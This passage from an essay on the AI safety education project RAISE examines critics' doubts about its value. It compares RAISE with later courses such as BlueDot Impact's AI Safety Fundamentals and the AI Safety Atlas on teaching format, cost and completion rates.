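Leong had suggested, as one possible reason for doubt, that anyone able to contribute significantly would not need an on-ramp. Peter McCluskey roughly agreed. He expected the most valuable contributions to come from new paradigms or from questions nobody had thought to ask, and he thought the necessary skills were hard to teach. He had the impression that RAISE was mostly trying to produce typical MIRI researchers. He argued that even if MIRI's approach was right, it needed unusually good people and would gain little from someone struggling to become a typical researcher.

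Richard Ngo, whom Alfrink later thanked for helping RAISE, found this phrasing odd because typical MIRI researchers are unusually good compared with researchers in general. He asked whether McCluskey meant that more people as good as MIRI's current staff would bring only minor benefits. McCluskey said he meant people good enough to look like MIRI researchers but unlikely to be more productive than the average one. He had been feeling pessimistic about MIRI's hiring when he wrote the comment. If MIRI was good at telling strong applicants from weak ones, he expected it to hire none of RAISE's graduates.

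McCluskey's argument implies that a course can achieve little, but it holds only if exceptional people gain nothing from one. A gifted researcher who would have mastered the papers alone might still save months by reading a clear explanation. His description of RAISE also fit the prerequisites track better than the main track, whose two published series both covered approaches from outside MIRI.

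Rohin Shah, who summarised new research in the field in his Alignment Newsletter, said his answer depended on what Leong meant by the project's goal. He was "all for" helping newcomers get up to speed, which he considered a significant part of his newsletter's value. He was less excited about mathematics courses, partly because they already existed. He also thought that mathematical knowledge was mostly not useful, although mathematical thinking was extremely useful. He thought the knowledge mattered more for MIRI's style of work, but probably still not very much.

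Issa Rice asked how mathematical knowledge differs from mathematical thinking. Shah answered that knowing Pythagoras' theorem is knowledge, while being able to prove it from first principles is thinking. Shah also counted working out that an extreme value affects an average more than a median as mathematical thinking, even without formulas. Two months later, Alfrink's first version of the sixth lesson contained a mistake of this kind.

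The prerequisites track did have students practise this sort of thinking. For example, they had to prove that two sets were equal and write arguments in a formal system to make their informal reasoning more rigorous. Shah's criticism applies more strongly to the long list of topics. The curriculum described a theorem about comparing the sizes of infinite sets as one that might have no strict relevance for students, but recommended it for their "general mathematical well-being".

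His objection would apply to any team's similar mathematics course, but not to the main track, which tried to do what he supported.

### Quality and numbers

An insider told RAISE that AI safety needed quality more than quantity, and thought that making a research-level understanding of the field easier to reach would not help.

Papers can be explained clearly without anyone having to accept weaker research. People who know the existing work well might even produce fewer weak papers. The insider's worry makes more sense if it is about who a course would attract.

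That matters a great deal if a few people do most of the valuable work. In *leogao's shortform*, a researcher who posts as leogao called the impact of research "super super long tailed" and thought research was not worth doing without aiming for the tail. Suppose that one newcomer in 100 is exceptional. A group of 100 then has a 63% chance of including at least one, and doubling the group raises the chance to 87%. But if the second hundred join only because of a course, and just one in 1,000 people like them is exceptional, the chance rises only to 67%.

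McCluskey's view that the best people would have entered the field anyway implies something like the lower figure. Alfrink believed that able people stayed out because the path was lonely and financially risky, which implies something closer to the higher one. He had met people who said they were stuck, but RAISE never measured how good they were at research. Its LessWrong project page described an imaginary recruiter who would pick out the best students from their answers to open problems. A real recruiter doing this might have provided some evidence.

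Calling for quality also gave RAISE little guidance on what to teach, because experts disagreed about which research was good. Habryka recommended the grant to Turner even though he thought Turner's work on limiting an AI system's side effects was very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems. Other researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about the work. Without their endorsement, he wrote, he would probably have refused the grant or made it smaller, and would have worried about diverting attention from better approaches and diluting the field.

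People who train newcomers still disagree about what the field lacks. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, argued that there were too few student groups and that dozens of top universities had none. They wanted more entrants, but sought them at strong universities. The founders of Lens Academy, a newer education project, worried more about depth of understanding. In *Superintelligence risk education that scales Lens Academy*, they wrote that more people were entering the field but often could not explain why alignment is hard. Their complaint resembles the insider's, but they responded by starting a project of their own.

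## How later AI safety courses compare

In November 2021 Alfrink added a note to the top of his *RAISE post-mortem* about AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course run by a group in Cambridge, England. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.) He thought the course looked likely to succeed, mainly because the organisers were "simply using existing materials instead of creating their own" and so could concentrate on running it. He was surprised that this seemed to matter more than money, time or senior staff, and "honestly perplexed" that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of doing this.

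### How the Cambridge course worked

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a discussion group. Newcomers often could not follow it and did not return, and experienced members kept explaining the same basics. That November Richard Ngo discussed the problem with Dewi Erwan of the local effective altruism group and offered to put together a structured reading list. From January to March 2021 they tried the list with ten people who led AI safety groups around the world, which also prepared them to lead discussions in later rounds.

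Erwan expected about 50 applications for the summer round and received about 260. The organisers accepted 168 people and recruited 28 facilitators.

The 2022 version of the curriculum, compiled by Ngo, included about two hours of preparation a week, consisting of four or five core readings and one exercise. Each reading had a time estimate. Some readings were single sections of longer works, and blog posts sometimes replaced the papers they described. Participants then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six with a facilitator. After seven weeks, they had about four weeks for a project of their own.

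In 2021 the organisers grouped people by career stage and by how much they knew about AI safety and machine learning. They offered facilitators a guide with prompts for each week and an hour of training, which included acting out a difficult discussion.

About 120 of the 168 participants (71%) attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. The 83 who answered the final survey rated the discussions 7.8 out of 10 and the readings 7.5, but the exercises only 5.7. Many had skipped the exercises because their facilitators never asked about them.

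After the course, respondents put their chance of a career in AI safety at 68% on average, up from 57.5% before it. They gave the earlier figure from memory, and half the participants did not answer.

### From Cambridge to BlueDot Impact

In 2022 the people who ran the course founded BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, to work on courses full-time. The course became known as AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF).

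BlueDot Impact offered places on its 2022 alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants, and later checked what those 342 people were doing. *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* reports that 18 of them were already working on AI safety when they joined, and that 123 (36%) were by early 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had wanted to enter the field before they took the course, and BlueDot credits the course with helping them get there sooner. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes that most of them would otherwise be doing something else.

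The figure of 20 is a better guide to the course's effect than 105, though it still relies on BlueDot's own interpretation of application forms and survey answers. The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 in all. If all 20 people entered the field because of the course, it cost about £7,500 for each of them.

BlueDot has since grown far larger than RAISE planned to be. By late 2026 it had taught more than 10,000 people, employed 20 staff and raised $71 million, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave it £300,000 in 2023. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* (2024) announced another £3.9 million over two years. A later grant, listed by the foundation Good Ventures, provides $25.6 million over three years.

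The teaching format has changed less than the budget. BlueDot Impact still pairs two to three hours of reading with a two-hour live discussion among about eight people, led by a facilitator. Only its short introduction for complete beginners is self-paced. Students usually start with *AGI Strategy*, which takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks, and can then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. Engineers and early researchers can also take the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, in which they publish a small project with weekly advice from an expert.

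BlueDot Impact tells prospective students that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". It does not explain which roles count or how many graduates would have found one anyway. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500, but in its description of the project course, BlueDot puts the number of alumni now working on making AI go well only in the hundreds. Both figures could be right if "graduates" excludes many of the people trained, or if recent students do much better than earlier ones. The study of the 2022 course is stronger evidence because BlueDot followed a known group of people and separated out those who had already planned to enter the field.

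### Was it the existing materials?

Alfrink was right about the work saved. RAISE took about three months to script and film a lesson. *I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew* describes an eight-week course in Christchurch, New Zealand, that about nine people attended each week. The organisers used BlueDot's materials, and the author estimates that the work took about 150 hours. Alfrink started RAISE with 10 to 15 spare hours a week, so he could have worked that many hours within four months.

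Borrowed readings are also easy to replace. In 2021 a former participant pointed out that the second week's readings assumed AGI would have large-scale goals. Ngo agreed and swapped in a text that examined that assumption. To make a similar change, RAISE would have had to write a new script and film again.

But RAISE had used existing materials too. Its prerequisites track sent students to textbooks, and it adapted most of its lessons on iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) from Christiano's posts. The IDA series supports Alfrink's point, since RAISE released all 14 parts within four weeks, but the prerequisites track fell far behind schedule despite relying on existing textbooks. Neither secured the funding RAISE needed to continue. Reuse made some lessons faster to produce, but it can't fully explain why one project grew and the other closed.

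RAISE's students worked alone, while students in the Cambridge course met weekly in small groups with a facilitator who had usually read more than they had. Many participants said they valued the meetings because the meetings made them do the reading beforehand.

RAISE's weekly study group was close to this format, but the team used it to produce lessons and then gave students the lessons without a group.

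One of the Cambridge organisers later put the course's completion rate at 75 to 80%, compared with about 20% for large open online courses. The comparison favours the discussion groups, because the Cambridge course selected its students and anyone can join an open course on a whim. Markov Grey took part in five AISF groups as a participant or facilitator, some of them independent of BlueDot. In an appeal for funds on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, Grey reported that about half the members left by the fourth week, and that often only two or three of the original 10 to 12 still attended regularly at the end. Grey was raising money for an alternative, but the Cambridge organisers had also seen attendance fall to zero in a few groups in 2021.

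Facilitation also takes a lot of labour. In 2021, facilitators reported spending an average of 2.6 hours a week outside their sessions. Including an hour and a half of weekly discussion, 28 facilitators would have put in about 800 hours over seven weeks. Each new discussion group needs someone to lead it, whereas more students can read a written lesson without adding work. BlueDot wrote that a shortage of facilitators was a significant barrier to growth in 2022. It now employs teaching fellows who each lead 5 to 10 groups.

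Alfrink therefore dismissed money as a factor too quickly. A reading list costs little, but the 2022 course cost several times the $30,000 that RAISE first requested for a whole year.

The Cambridge course was also less ambitious. It covered the field in about 25 hours of scheduled reading and discussion, or 34 at the pace participants reported. RAISE's two main series needed about twelve full days and covered only inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and IDA. IRL took up part of one week in Ngo's list. An introductory course can reuse short existing explanations. RAISE wanted to bring students up to research level and had fewer existing explanations to reuse.

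Finally, RAISE's team lacked the research experience to choose the readings well, as Habryka had objected in Leong's thread. Ngo knew the field well enough to cut it down to a few hours a week, and had written some of the readings. A rule to use existing materials would not have given the 2017 team the judgement to choose among them.

### How much could RAISE have borrowed?

Many of the Cambridge readings did not exist when RAISE was active. The November 2021 list gave publication years for 27 core readings in its seven main weeks.

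| Year of publication | Core readings |
|---|---|
| 2012 to 2016 | 4 |
| 2017 | 1 |
| 2018 | 3 |
| 2019 | 8 |
| 2020 or 2021 | 11 |

At most five of the 27 were available in 2017, and eight by the end of 2018. Another eight came out in 2019, some of them after RAISE stopped in June. Alfrink therefore could not have run the Cambridge course as it stood.

He could have run a rougher one using the best texts available in 2018. The publication dates of readings on later lists understate what was available then, because a good curator replaces older readings as better ones appear. For example, to explain how an AI system might learn the wrong goal, the 2021 list used a text from 2019, and the 2022 list used a paper from 2022. Some suitable readings did exist in 2018, and the 2021 list included papers from that year on amplification, training AI systems through debate, and agent foundations. RAISE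 also had its own list of papers on corrigibility.

The biggest gap was probably in clear introductions. Ngo filled part of it with a 2020 series on the case for worrying about AGI and a 2021 primer on machine learning. Ngo, who was also the curator, had therefore written some of the "existing materials" that impressed Alfrink. The optional items in 2022 included a video that Robert Miles, RAISE's former lecturer, had made for his own audience.

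### Courses that wrote their own material

Alfrink's explanation also suggests that other courses would struggle if they wrote their own lessons. Two later projects wrote their own and reached students, although both had advantages that RAISE lacked.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, spent about eight months on *Introduction to ML Safety*, a 2022 course for people who already knew machine learning. It had recorded lectures, readings, and written and programming assignments, like an ordinary university course.

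The Center used Hendrycks's course that summer in a ten-week programme called Machine Learning Safety Scholars. Students spent the first five weeks on machine learning and deep learning, then about three on the course, with time for an optional project at the end. Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme, reported that more than 450 people applied, just over 100 got in and 63 graduated.

All the course material was free online, so Woodside had to offer students something they could not get by studying alone. The programme set deadlines, offered 16 hours a week of office hours with teaching assistants and paid a stipend of $4,500 for nine weeks. Almost half the graduates spent more than 30 hours a week on it. Most said they would not have taken part without the stipend, but it probably also encouraged cheating. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism.

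The discussion sections went badly. There were too few teaching assistants to lead every small group, so the assistants moved between online breakout rooms. Putting students in a group was not enough to make them talk, and some found that everyone else had their cameras off. Woodside decided to hold future discussions only with a designated facilitator.

The Future Fund, a grant programme of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded the summer programme through its regranting scheme. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had turned RAISE down, funded Woodside for the first half. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety released a textbook, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, with its own online course.

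The other project, *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), is a free online textbook on the field from the French Center for AI Safety, written as a direct reaction to reading lists. The team argued in its first Manifund appeal that one link in a syllabus leads to much more reading, because a newcomer opens a blog post, meets an idea it does not explain and has to follow several more links. Different writers also use different names for the same problem. According to the team, 90% of participants at one series of boot camps preferred a draft of the book to BlueDot's materials. Segerie had taught at those boot camps, which may have biased participants in the book's favor.

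The Atlas team had similar reasons to RAISE for writing, and cited the same 2017 essay on research debt that had inspired Alfrink. But its members had far more teaching experience. Segerie had taught over 200 students, including in a university seminar whose syllabus was loosely based on AISF. The team knew where students got lost in the borrowed readings before it wrote replacements.

Even so, writing was slow. The team worked for seven or eight months without funding. Ryan Kidd, a donor on Manifund, then paid for the minimum needed to start full-time work, noting that Segerie had tested early chapters on several student groups. Open Philanthropy also contributed to the first six months. When the team appealed for funding in 2025, in Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, it still had only one full-time member. It estimated that improving a section took at least 20 hours, so one round of improvements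 to nine chapters of three to five sections each would take 540 to 900 hours. Making a video took about 40. The team asked for €94,000 for a year of this and other work.

According to the same appeal, the Atlas had reached more than 400 students at several institutions. In a later comment on Manifund, Segerie put the number at thousands a year. Most of them found the Atlas through a course that someone else ran. One was AI Safety Collab, which the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) organised for local groups. From August to October 2025 it offered eight weeks of study and an optional four-week project, using the Atlas for the technical track and BlueDot's materials for governance.

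Completion rates give little sign that borrowed readings hold students better than new ones:

| Course | Materials | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2021 | Mostly borrowed | Attended at least three-quarters of discussions | 71% |
| BlueDot alignment course, June 2024 | Mostly borrowed | Attended session 8 | 67% |
| Machine Learning Safety Scholars, 2022 | Partly new | Graduated | About 60% |
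| AI Safety Collab, before 2025 | Atlas in at least one round | Completed, not defined | 63% |

The measures differ too much to rank the courses. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that only 50% of participants on the same BlueDot course completed a project. The 60% at Machine Learning Safety Scholars is impressive given that students had to pass nearly all of a set of demanding assignments, but they were also paid. All four courses had a timetable and staff or volunteers who expected students to turn up. RAISE published no completion figures, and none of these courses compared its groups with people studying the same material alone.

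### Did anyone learn from RAISE?

Ngo is the most likely link between RAISE and the Cambridge course, since he helped RAISE and later designed the Cambridge curriculum. When Alfrink shared his note in November 2021, Ngo replied that he was also confused about why he had not thought of using existing materials when they discussed RAISE. But he gave other reasons for the Cambridge format. It followed earlier university programmes in effective altruism, and he did not have time to write much himself. He had also started from a specific group of people with a problem, and thought about what would have helped him most when he was new to the field.

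The other organisers do not credit RAISE either. BlueDot Impact recalls that when its founders looked for a way into AI safety in 2021, "There were no courses", although RAISE's lessons were still online. The Atlas team compared its book with several other efforts to explain the field, but not with RAISE.

Several of Alfrink's lessons match what later organisers did. BlueDot pays many of its facilitators, has multi-year funding and began with someone who knew the subject. But no organiser of these courses is known to have made those choices because of RAISE.
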